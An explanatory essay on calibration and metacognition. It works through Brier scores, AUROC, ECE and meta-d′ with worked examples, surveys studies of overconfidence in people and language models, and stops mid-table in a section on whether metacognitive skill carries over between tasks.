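# Is Knowing Your Own Limits the Same Skill as Forecasting the World?

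## What it means to be calibrated about the world and about oneself

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to what people believe about themselves. A student who is 70% sure of each of a hundred exam answers should have about seventy of them right. Meteorologists developed many of the measures for forecasts of events, while psychologists have studied people's confidence in their own answers as part of metacognition, which is how people monitor and judge their own thinking. Both kinds of calibration now matter for language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them about the future and also use their stated confidence to decide which answers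 to check. A person or program that forecasts events well may not judge itself well.

### Four questions for one forecaster

We can ask the same forecaster four questions: whether an event will happen, whether their answer is right, whether they will solve a task they have not tried, and how many of twenty tasks they will get right.

"Will this event happen?" is a world question because the outcome, such as the result of an election or a football game, does not depend on who is forecasting it. The other three are self-assessments, since a different forecaster might have given a different answer, solved the task or scored higher on the twenty.

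| Question | What it concerns | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Will this event happen? | The world | The event |
| Is your answer right? | The forecaster's answer, held against the world | The event or fact, once the answer is fixed |
| Will you solve this task, which you have not tried? | The forecaster's ability | The attempt |
| How many of these twenty will you get right? | The forecaster's ability over a whole set | The score |

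The question "Is your answer right?" can seem to be about either the forecaster or the world. Once the forecaster has said "the home team will win", whether that is right is a fact about the game. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, therefore classed the question as one about the world. They had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer was true, which they called P(True). In their set-up the model couldn't distinguish its own text from text supplied by somebody else, so "is your answer right?" and "is this answer right?" were the same question.

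In a chat, judging one's own answer is not quite the same as judging someone else's, since the format marks who wrote what. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers that appeared to come from the user. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Because the answers were identical, the extra confidence came only from the label of ownership. That is a good reason to count "is your answer right?" as a self-assessment, even though whether the answer is right depends on facts about the world.

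Predicting whether you will succeed at a task you haven't tried is more plainly a judgment about yourself. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know", and compared it with the share of a model's repeated attempts that were correct. They also recognized that a model might learn how hard questions are in general without learning anything about itself. A teacher who has set the same exam for years can predict which problems a new student will miss. Accurate predictions of one's own success can therefore come from knowledge of the task, knowledge of oneself, or both.

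In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 people and two chatbots to pick the winners of American professional football games over ten weeks of the 2023–24 season. After each pick, participants rated how likely it was to be right, on a scale from 50% ("toss-up") to 100% ("guaranteed"). At the end, they estimated how many of their picks would be right. The same participants thus forecast both the games and their own accuracy, neither of which could be known until the games were over.

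### How calibration and discrimination come apart

Ada and Ben forecast the same ten events, five of which will happen. Ada gives each event 50%. Ben gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the events they give each probability happen exactly that often. But Ada's forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false.

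Another forecaster, Cara, sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 100% where he says 80%, and 0% where he says 20%. She discriminates as well as Ben but is badly calibrated, because a fifth of the forecasts she makes with certainty are wrong.

Cara is overconfident. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. Each forecast of a yes-or-no event implies an answer and a level of confidence in that answer. Cara is 100% confident ten times and right eight times, so her overconfidence is 20 percentage points. Ben is 80% confident and right eight times in ten, so his is zero. The average must use confidence in the chosen answer. Cara's probabilities for the events themselves average 50%, and half of the events happened, so comparing those two figures would not reveal her overconfidence.

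Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) applied this definition to eleven language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across all question sets, the models' stated confidence in their favoured answers averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%, an overconfidence of nine points.

A group's average error can be close to zero even when its members are poorly calibrated. In the football study by Cash and colleagues, participants predicted 60.6% of games correctly and estimated their accuracy at 58.7%, so as a group they were slightly underconfident and looked almost perfectly calibrated. Individually, they misjudged their own success rate by an average of 15.7 percentage points, but the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out.

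### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Ada is off by 0.5 every time, so she scores 0.5² = 0.25. Ben is off by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two, so he scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Cara is exactly right eight times and completely wrong twice, so she scores 0.20. She beats Ada despite her false certainty because she can usually distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

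The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states x, her expected score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p). Her choice of x affects only the first term, which is zero when x = p, so she gets the best expected score only by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

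Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the fraction of all the events that happened. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. The other two parts are calculated by grouping events that received the same probability. Calibration error is the squared difference between that probability and the fraction of the group that happened, averaged over all the events. Discrimination is the squared difference between the group's fraction and b, averaged in the same way.

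With five events out of ten, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Events occurred in each of Ben's groups as often as he forecast, so his calibration error is 0. The shares in his groups are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the overall share, so his discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09 and his score is 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16, as before. Ada has one group, which matches the overall share, so her calibration error and discrimination are both 0 and her score is 0.25. Cara has the same discrimination as Ben but a calibration error of 0.2² = 0.04, so her score is 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.09 = 0.20.

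Real forecasters differ in the same way. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) used a refined version of Murphy's split to analyse day-ahead solar flare forecasts from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were better calibrated than Trinity College Dublin's, with a calibration error of 0.007 against 0.034, but Dublin's discriminated better, at 0.052 against 0.035. Their Brier scores, 0.184 for the Korean agency and 0.193 for Dublin, are close and don't show this difference. The difference matters in practice because poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Someone who knows Cara's record can read her 100% as 80% and recover Ben's forecasts, but no relabelling of Ada's 50% will separate the events that happen from those that don't.

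The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. The American weather agency NOAA scored 0.144 on the solar flares. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 questions from the betting site Polymarket, and their best arrangement of the model scored 0.153. Claude improved on a constant forecast by 0.096 and NOAA by 0.067, even though NOAA's score was lower, because uncertainty was 0.249 for the betting questions and 0.211 for the flares.

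A common problem in comparing forecasting with self-assessment is that Brier scores depend on how often the outcome occurs. A model that solves 90% of its tasks can predict a 90% chance of success on every task and get a Brier score of 0.09, even if it can't distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. For events that happen half the time, predicting 50% every time gets a score of 0.25. A model may therefore get a better (lower) Brier score on questions about itself than on questions about the world only because it has a high success rate.

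### Two other common measures

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that, in a random pair of one event that happened and one that did not, the event that happened received the higher probability, with ties counting half. For self-assessments, each pair is one success and one failure. Ben's forecasts give 25 pairs, of which 16 are in the right order, 8 are tied and 1 is in the wrong order, so his AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.8. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so Cara's is also 0.8.

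Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence.

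| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (always 50%) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben (80% or 20%) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cara (100% or 0%) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the calibration of one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got three very different plots. Language model researchers also use different bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty.

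### Judging oneself before and after the attempt

Psychologists use the same two ideas under other names. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" when it concerns one's own answers. Cash and colleagues call it "relative accuracy" or "resolution", and they call calibration "absolute accuracy". Steyvers and Peters also warn that most measures of sensitivity rise when someone gets better at the task, whether or not their self-judgment has improved. This applies to AUROC, but another measure, meta-d′, corrects for it.

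It also matters when someone is asked how confident they are. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes in-advance confidence, the chance of success stated before an attempt, from after-the-fact confidence, the chance of being right stated once there is an answer. A person needs the first to decide whether to start a costly job, and the second to decide whether to use a finished answer. After-the-fact confidence can also draw on evidence from the attempt itself, such as whether the person got stuck halfway or remembered the answer at once.

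Separating predictions made before a task from judgments made afterward is easy with people but takes some care with language models. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Many recent models reason at length before they reply, and such a model could solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning and then report a "prediction" about work already done. To prevent this, the researchers set the reasoning allowance to zero. On longer tasks, where a model takes dozens of steps, they asked again after every step, and those estimates fall somewhere between predictions and after-the-fact judgments.

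### How a language model states a probability

A language model can express confidence in words, by writing "I am 70% sure" as a person would, or through the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

The other route is to read confidence from the probabilities the model computes at each step for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If a multiple-choice question has options A to D, the researcher can read off the probability of each letter. For an open question, the researcher can use P(True), which means showing the model its proposed answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading off the probability of "true". Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They did not expect this to hold if a model had to choose without seeing the options, because "Washington" and "George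 Washington, the first US president" would then split the probability of a single answer. In a related method, the researcher asks the same question many times and takes the agreement among the answers as the confidence.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can disagree badly. On 2,487 American medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that every model tested stated confidence above 80%, in multiples of five, whether its answer was right or wrong. The token probabilities were also high, but they exceeded 80% significantly more often for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Steyvers and Peters report that in earlier work, too, token probabilities generally track accuracy more closely than stated confidence does. But token probabilities are not always reliable, since Sanz-Guerrero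 and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant damages calibration.

Most users see only the confidence a model expresses in words, but researchers can often measure it from token probabilities instead. Their choice of method can distort a comparison between forecasting and self-knowledge. If a study takes a model's election forecasts from its written percentages and its confidence in its own answers from token probabilities, a gap between the two may come entirely from the difference in method.

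## When a forecast already says how likely you are to be right

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance and then picks "yes" seems to have already said how sure they are of the pick. If so, forecasting the world and judging one's own picks are the same skill.

### From the event to the pick

The argument has four premises.

1. A forecaster gives an event a probability of 70%.
2. She picks "yes", and she knows both her pick and her probability.
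3. Her pick is right if the event happens and wrong if it doesn't.
4. Two statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances must have the same probability.

She must therefore give her pick a 70% chance of being right. If she had given the event a 30% chance and picked "no", the same steps would lead to 70%.

The third premise only defines what it means for a pick to be right, and the fourth is a rule of probability. The first two are easier to dispute. People often answer a question without settling on a probability, so they have no forecast from which their confidence could follow. They may also misjudge how sure they are. The fourth premise is a sound rule, but the language models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested broke it by giving identical answers different confidence depending on who seemed to have written them.

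If a forecaster obeys the rule and her forecasts of events are calibrated, her confidence in her picks is calibrated too. Her picks at 70% confidence are "yes" for events she gave a 70% chance and "no" for events she gave a 30% chance. If she is calibrated, seven in ten of the first group happen and seven in ten of the second do not, so 70% of these picks are right, whatever the sizes of the two groups. If only 60% of them are right, her forecasts of events must be miscalibrated too.

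The converse fails. Suppose Dan makes 200 forecasts:

| Dan's forecast | Events | How many happen | His pick | Picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 80 | Yes | 80 |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | No | 60 |
| Both together | 200 | 120 | | 140, or 70% |

Dan is 70% confident in every pick and right 70% of the time, so his confidence in his picks is calibrated. But his forecasts are ten points too low in both groups. His "yes" picks do better than he expects and his "no" picks do worse, and the two errors cancel because the groups are the same size. With 300 events in the first group instead of 100, his picks would be right 75% of the time. Even when the errors cancel, the forecasts can mislead someone who relies on them. Homes that he gives a 30% chance of flooding would flood 40% of the time.

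Larger errors can cancel when there are more than two possible answers. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) describes a hypothetical program that names the most likely disease for each patient, always with 60% confidence. For half the patients it names one disease and is right 20% of the time, and for the other half it names another and is always right. It is right 60% of the time overall, but 60% is the wrong confidence for every patient. The paper also reports a milder version in a real image classifier. Among pictures where the classifier's confidence averaged about 55%, its accuracy was also about 55%, but it was right roughly 20% of the time when it chose one category and 90% when it chose another. Confidence that matches accuracy across all of a program's top choices is therefore weak evidence that its individual forecasts are good.

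### What a forecaster should expect to score

A forecast also implies an expected Brier score. If a forecaster states the probability p that she believes, her expected score is p(1 − p), by the earlier formula for honest forecasts. At 70%, that is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected score peaks at 0.25 for a 50% forecast and falls to zero at 0% or 100%.

For questions with several possible outcomes, the usual version of the score adds up the squared errors on all of them. Call the sum of the squared probabilities S. If an outcome with probability q happens, the forecaster's score is (1 − q)² plus the squares of the other probabilities, which comes to 1 − 2q + S. The average of q, weighted by her own probabilities, is S. Her expected score is therefore 1 − 2S + S, or

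expected score = 1 − S

Someone who gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10% has S = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 and should expect a score of 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. On a yes-or-no question this version gives 2p(1 − p), twice the earlier figure, because it counts the same error once for "yes" and once for "no".

The forecaster averages these figures to get her expected score over many questions. Ben, who always says 80% or 20%, should expect 0.16, which is what he scored. Cara, who is always certain, should expect 0 but scored 0.20. The number of correct picks works the same way. A forecaster who is 70% sure of each of twenty picks should expect fourteen to be right, and if she predicts eleven she contradicts herself. Someone who gives 70% to every event and expects a Brier score of 0.10 also contradicts herself, because that is the expected score for forecasts of about 89%. The contradiction doesn't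 show which judgment is wrong, since she may have learned from her past scores that her 70% forecasts are too cautious.

In that case she knows something that her forecasts leave out. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when anyone can predict a forecaster's score better than the forecaster's own p(1 − p). Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the Brier score,

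actual score − expected score = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The forecast fixes the second factor, so to predict the difference, one must predict y − p, which means knowing in which cases the forecasts are too high or too low. The researchers proved that the score can be predicted better only if the forecasts are miscalibrated for some group of cases that the predictor can identify. They also trained programs to predict other programs' errors on data about loan defaults and bank marketing. The error predictors did best against the worst-calibrated forecasters and gained almost nothing against well-calibrated ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends the result from squared errors to right-or-wrong errors.

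So a forecaster who can tell where her forecasts go wrong should correct them, and after that, a separate self-assessment adds no information. Sometimes the forecaster lacks the useful information. For example, a hospital that uses an X-ray program built elsewhere may be able to predict the program's mistakes from patients' medical histories, which the program never had. But the hospital could also use those histories to improve the diagnoses.

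The result doesn't reveal errors in forecasts of 50%, because 1 − 2p is zero there. Ada, who always says 50%, could predict her score of 0.25 perfectly even if 90% of the events occurred. Her accurate self-assessment, like Dan's record on picks, doesn't prove that her forecasts are good.

### Where the argument stops

You can't infer from someone's election forecasts whether they can repair a bicycle. A mechanic and a novice could agree on every fact about the bicycle, including how often people manage the repair, and still have very different chances of fixing it, because success depends on the person's skill, effort and tools.

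A forecaster can also give a probability to "I will repair this bicycle." But that probability needs its own evidence, and being calibrated about elections doesn't guarantee being calibrated about repairs. The prediction can also change the result, because someone who expects to fail may borrow better tools or may not try.

A single probability also doesn't show why the forecaster is unsure. For example, she might be given three coins. The first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and she doesn't know which. The third is biased by an unknown amount, with every chance of heads from 0 to 100% equally likely. Before seeing any tosses, she should give heads a 50% chance for each coin. Her uncertainty about the fair coin comes from chance, so earlier tosses shouldn't change her forecast. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Her uncertainty about the second coin is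 epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge, and one toss will remove it.

Her expected Brier score can be split the same way. Let c be the coin's true chance of heads, which she may not know, and let m be her forecast, which is the average of the values c might have. Then

m(1 − m) = average of c(1 − c) + variance of c

The first term on the right is uncertainty from chance, and the variance (how widely the possible values of c are spread) is uncertainty from missing knowledge.

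| Coin | Forecast of heads | From chance | From missing knowledge | Forecast after one head | Forecast of two heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Two heads or two tails | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown bias | 50% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 67% | 33% |

All three forecasts imply 50% confidence in the pick and an expected score of 0.25. Someone who hears only "50%" can't tell whether more research would help. The last column shows that another question about the world can distinguish the forecasts, so the forecaster may not need to report on her own state of mind. Real cases are harder than coins. Gollakota and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many ways to split a trained model's uncertainty, not all with rigorous guarantees.

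### Looking outward to learn what you believe

The argument's second premise was that the forecaster knows her own forecast. Philosophers disagree about how people know what they believe. In 1982 Gareth Evans suggested that they mostly don't need to look inward. To answer "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", he would consider the same facts as for "Will there be a third world war?", with his eyes "directed outward—upon the world" (quoted in Tang's *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*). Philosophers call this idea transparency, because the person looks through the belief to what it is about. If it also holds for degrees of belief, people find out how sure they are that an event will happen by asking how likely it is.

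*Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that political turmoil is evidence about a war, but not obviously about what anyone believes. The philosopher Alex Byrne responds to this puzzle by arguing that the method can hardly go wrong, because a person who concludes that it is raining thereby believes it, so "I believe it is raining" will be true.

In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) objects that the method may create the belief it is supposed to reveal. Someone asked whether she believes it is raining might look out of the window, form a belief and report it, although she had none when asked. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. To report a belief she already held, she must use only the information already in her mind, which in Gertler's view is a way of looking inward. Stoljar (2019)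 defends Evans's observation on other grounds, arguing that rationality includes a requirement to believe that you are in a conscious state when you are in one.

Degrees of belief raise a further difficulty. With the coin that has either two heads or two tails, the forecaster knows that the objective chance of heads is 0 or 100%, yet she is 50% confident of heads. Asking about the chance won't tell her how sure she is. Asking how strongly her evidence supports heads gives the right answer for the coin, but Tang argues that this method fails in other cases. A person may still be 70% sure of something a reliable friend told her, long after she has forgotten the conversation and has no evidence left to weigh.

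Tang's other example is a trainee doctor who can't interpret a patient's test results. A senior doctor tells him how likely the tumour is to be benign, but a noise stops him from hearing whether the answer was "very likely" or "very unlikely". The trainee knows that the evidence points strongly one way, but not which way, and he is 50% confident that the tumour is benign. He could average the two probabilities, but the weights would again be his own degrees of confidence. Transparency therefore seems to describe many ordinary cases without explaining how people know their confidence in general.

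### Doubting your own judgment

You can know exactly how sure you are of a claim and still be wrong to be that sure. But the implication argument leaves you little room to doubt your own confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that someone who is more than 99% sure of a claim, and knows it, can't coherently put the chance that she is confidently wrong about it at 5%. She can only be confidently wrong if the claim is false, and she has given that less than a 1% chance.

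But people do get evidence that they are unreliable. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when somebody points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should become less sure of her diagnosis. A rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same tests has no reason to, because the lost sleep is evidence about her and not about the patient's symptoms.

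Sherrilyn Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), offers a rule for such cases. Suppose an eyewitness is 95% sure that John is the murderer, then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If she concludes that when she is 95% sure of such a thing, the chance that it is true is 70%, then under Roush's rule she should now be 70% sure. The rule rests on a widely accepted principle that people should match their confidence to what they believe the objective chance to be. Roush describes the witness as treating herself "as if I were another", discounting her own testimony as she would a stranger's. The rule can also raise confidence, if the evidence is that she has been too cautious.

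Cara could use this rule to correct her 100% forecasts to 80%. Her forecasts would then agree with her confidence in her picks again, as the implication argument requires. But she would be correcting them with evidence about her own record, which she could not get from knowledge of the events alone.

Critics have raised several objections to the rule and to others like it:

- It may never stop. Having moved to 70%, the witness could ask how reliable she is at 70%, and so on. Roush replies that each new correction needs new evidence. The relevant record for a second correction would be cases in which she began at 95% and then moved to 70%, and few people have enough of those to learn from.
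- It may reward bad reasoning. In another example from the encyclopedia, Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident, Ana's confidence seems as reasonable as Anton's. A rule could tell Ana to side with the conclusion that the evidence really supports, but she couldn't follow it, because she doesn't know that she has misread the evidence.
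- It may ignore how common things are. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that matching confidence to expected reliability relies on the base-rate fallacy. For example, a doctor may be right about 90% of patients, sick or healthy, while testing for a disease that one in a hundred has. Only about 8% of the people she diagnoses will have it, so she shouldn't be 90% sure of a diagnosis. This counts against using a general success rate. Roush's rule uses the chance that this particular claim is true when the person is this confident, and a correct estimate of that chance already takes the rarity of the disease into account.

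Roush also has to explain how the witness can doubt herself without contradiction. The rule works only if she is slightly unsure what her own degree of belief is. But *Knowledge of One's Own Credences* (2025) describes a problem, which goes back to David Hume, with allowing such uncertainty. If a person is 95% sure of something but not certain that her confidence is 95%, a standard rule of probability seems to lower the 95%, and doubts about that doubt seem to lower it further.

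### Predicting yourself as you would predict anyone else

Some philosophers think that self-knowledge needs no special method. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, traces this view to Frank Ramsey and David Lewis, for whom how strongly a person believes something shows in what they would do. We work out how sure people are from their choices and the evidence they have seen, and we can do the same for ourselves. Ramsey doubted that people could measure their confidence by a feeling of conviction, because they often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds a related view, that people interpret themselves with the same mental system they use to interpret others, but with more evidence about themselves, including their own inner speech and mental images.

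On this view, self-assessment is ordinary forecasting about a person you know unusually well. To predict whether you will pass an exam, you would consider your past marks, the difficulty of the exam and how long you have studied. A friend who knew all this could predict as well as you could.

Dogramaci objects that behaviour doesn't settle how sure a person is. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Mathematical results called representation theorems let us work out a single set of probabilities from someone's choices, but only if we assume that the person's beliefs obey the laws of probability, and many people's may not. Dogramaci thinks it more natural to suppose that we have some direct access to our own degrees of belief. We can usually say that we are fairly sure of something without observing what we do.

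This objection is about how people know their present confidence. It doesn't show that they can predict their own success better than a well-informed observer could. Psychologists have studied how well people predict their own behaviour, and researchers have tested whether language models have information about their own limits that other models can't get by observing them.

### Four tests of "the same skill"

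People can mean different things when they call two abilities the same skill. Running and swimming both depend on fitness, and training for one may help with the other, but a good runner can still be unable to swim. Four tests can give different answers for forecasting and self-assessment:

1. One judgment implies the other. A stated probability implies a level of confidence in a pick and an expected score. It doesn't imply a chance of success at an untried task. This test needs no experiment, because it concerns what people ought to conclude and not what they actually do.
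2. People or models that are good at one are good at the other. Researchers can check this by measuring both in the same group. A link could still come from something more general, such as intelligence or ease with numbers, that helps with two separate skills.
3. Training one improves the other. This is stronger evidence than a link between scores, but a forecaster who learns to lower all her probabilities a little may become better calibrated about both the world and herself with no gain in discrimination.
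4. Both use the same information or mechanism. If an observer with the same evidence predicts a person's success as well as the person does, self-assessment may need no private information. If damage to some part of a brain or a model spoils its confidence in its own answers but leaves its forecasts intact, the two rely at least partly on different machinery.

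## How accurately people judge their own answers and abilities

Someone who can tell which of her quiz answers are wrong may not notice when her memory is wrong. If self-judgment varies that much from task to task, there is no single skill to compare with forecasting. Psychologists have tested this by asking the same people to rate their confidence on several unrelated tasks. They have also asked people to estimate how well they did overall, and the errors in those estimates differ from the errors in confidence ratings.

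### Measuring insight into single answers

In a typical experiment, Eva sees two circles of dots for less than a second, says which has more, and rates her confidence. She says "left" on 84% of the trials where the left circle has more dots, and on 16% of the trials where the right one does.

Psychologists measure her skill with d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each pair of circles gives Eva a noisy impression of which side has more. Her impressions form one bell curve when the left side has more and another when the right side does. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′:

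d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Eva's hit rate is 84% and her false alarm rate is 16%. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, about +1 for 84% and −1 for 16%, so her d′, the difference between the two positions, is about 2.

If Eva starts to favour "left", she might give that answer on 93% of the left-hand trials and 31% of the right-hand ones. Her accuracy falls from 84% to 81%, but her d′ is still 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 because she sees the dots as well as before.

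The same idea works for telling right answers from wrong ones. A hit is now a right answer that Eva gave with high confidence, and a false alarm is a wrong answer she gave with high confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that putting these rates into the formula for d′ doesn't work. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, and confidence in right and wrong answers doesn't follow such curves. As a result, a person's score can change just because she gives high ratings more readily.

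AUROC, the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, doesn't require that assumption, but it does depend on how good someone is at the task. A person who can't see the dots at all will get half the answers right by luck, and she can't tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones, however good her insight is.

Skill also affects AUROC above chance level. Suppose Eva's and Finn's confidence perfectly reflects their impressions. Signal detection theory then gives Eva an AUROC of 0.80, but Finn, whose d′ is only 1, gets 0.66. Finn would seem to have less insight than Eva, although they differ only in eyesight. Comparing AUROCs could also create a false link between people's insight on two tasks, since people who are good at both tasks would have a high AUROC on both.

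Meta-d′ solves this by converting a person's confidence ratings into the d′ that someone with perfect insight would need to produce them. Gita sees the dots as well as Eva, but her AUROC is only 0.66. Someone with perfect insight would have that AUROC at a d′ of 1, so Gita's meta-d′ is 1. Dividing it by her actual d′ of 2 gives a metacognitive efficiency of 0.5. In Fleming and Lau's terms, she loses half of the evidence behind her answers when she rates her confidence.

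| Person | Right answers | d′ | AUROC | Meta-d′ | Efficiency (meta-d′/d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 84% | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| Finn | 69% | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Gita | 84% | 2 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.5 |

Efficiency can be above 1 if people rate their confidence using evidence they didn't have when they answered, such as noticing a slip just after pressing the key. Like AUROC, it doesn't measure calibration, so someone who is far too sure of everything can still have perfect efficiency.

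### Does insight carry over between tasks?

If people have one general ability to judge their answers, those with high efficiency in one task should tend to have high efficiency in others. This seems to hold within perception. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011) reported that insight correlated strongly between two visual tasks, although skill at the tasks did not. A 2018 meta-analysis of 19 experiments found an average correlation of 0.55 between perceptual tasks, but only 0.09 between perception and memory, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

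Those averages included many small studies. Earlier studies of the question mostly had between 23 and 52 participants, which is few enough to easily miss a modest correlation. In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018) calculated that if the true correlation is about 0.25, a study of 24 people will detect it only 22% of the time.

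Imprecise measurement makes the problem worse. Efficiency compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones, so it takes many answers to measure well, and it can take absurd values when d′ is close to zero. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.5, but half of the variation in each set of scores is noise, researchers should expect to observe only 0.25.

Lee and colleagues also suspected that the format of the questions mattered. They ran three online experiments with 100 people each, using patterns of circles for both a visual task and a memory task. When people chose between two patterns in both tasks, efficiency correlated at 0.31. The correlation fell to 0.07 when the memory task instead showed one pattern and asked whether it had appeared before, and it was 0.09 when both tasks used yes-or-no questions. The researchers traced the low correlations to "no" answers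 in the memory task, where people had to judge their confidence from the absence of a memory. Some earlier studies may therefore have failed to find a link because of the format of their questions.

In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They gave 181 young adults in France four tasks, each with 40 two-choice questions. Participants remembered word pairs, answered general knowledge questions, compared dots, and took a working memory test with letters and numbers. They rated their confidence after every answer.

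People who were confident in one task tended to be confident in the others, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.39. These correlations were significant for five of the six pairs of tasks and narrowly missed significance for word memory and dot comparison. Efficiency also correlated in five of the six pairs, with correlations ranging from 0.28, again for word memory and dot comparison, to 0.69 for general knowledge and dot comparison. Skill at general knowledge was unrelated to skill at comparing dots, so shared skill can't explain the 0.69 correlation.

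But these figures depend heavily on the statistical method. Forty answers are too few to measure one person's efficiency precisely, so the researchers used a hierarchical method. It estimates everyone's efficiency and the correlations together, allowing for the uncertainty in each person's score. When they estimated each person's efficiency separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two of the six remained significant. In their simulations, the hierarchical method performed better when there were few answers per person. But some of the same researchers later warned in a review that it can also inflate correlations (Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, 2023, *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*). They had also planned to use AUROC but switched to meta-d′ after collecting the data. The switch was sensible because AUROC depends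 on skill, but it means that the main result was not the one they had set out to test.

A larger study found a much wider gap between how well confidence and efficiency carry over from one task to another. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, Benwell, Mohr and colleagues (2022) had 473 people compare dots and say which of two countries had more people, with well over a hundred questions in each task. People's general level of confidence correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, but their efficiency correlated at only 0.09. The researchers estimated each person's efficiency separately, so the fair comparison is with the lower set of figures from the French study.

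| Study | People | Tasks | Correlation in confidence level | Correlation in efficiency |
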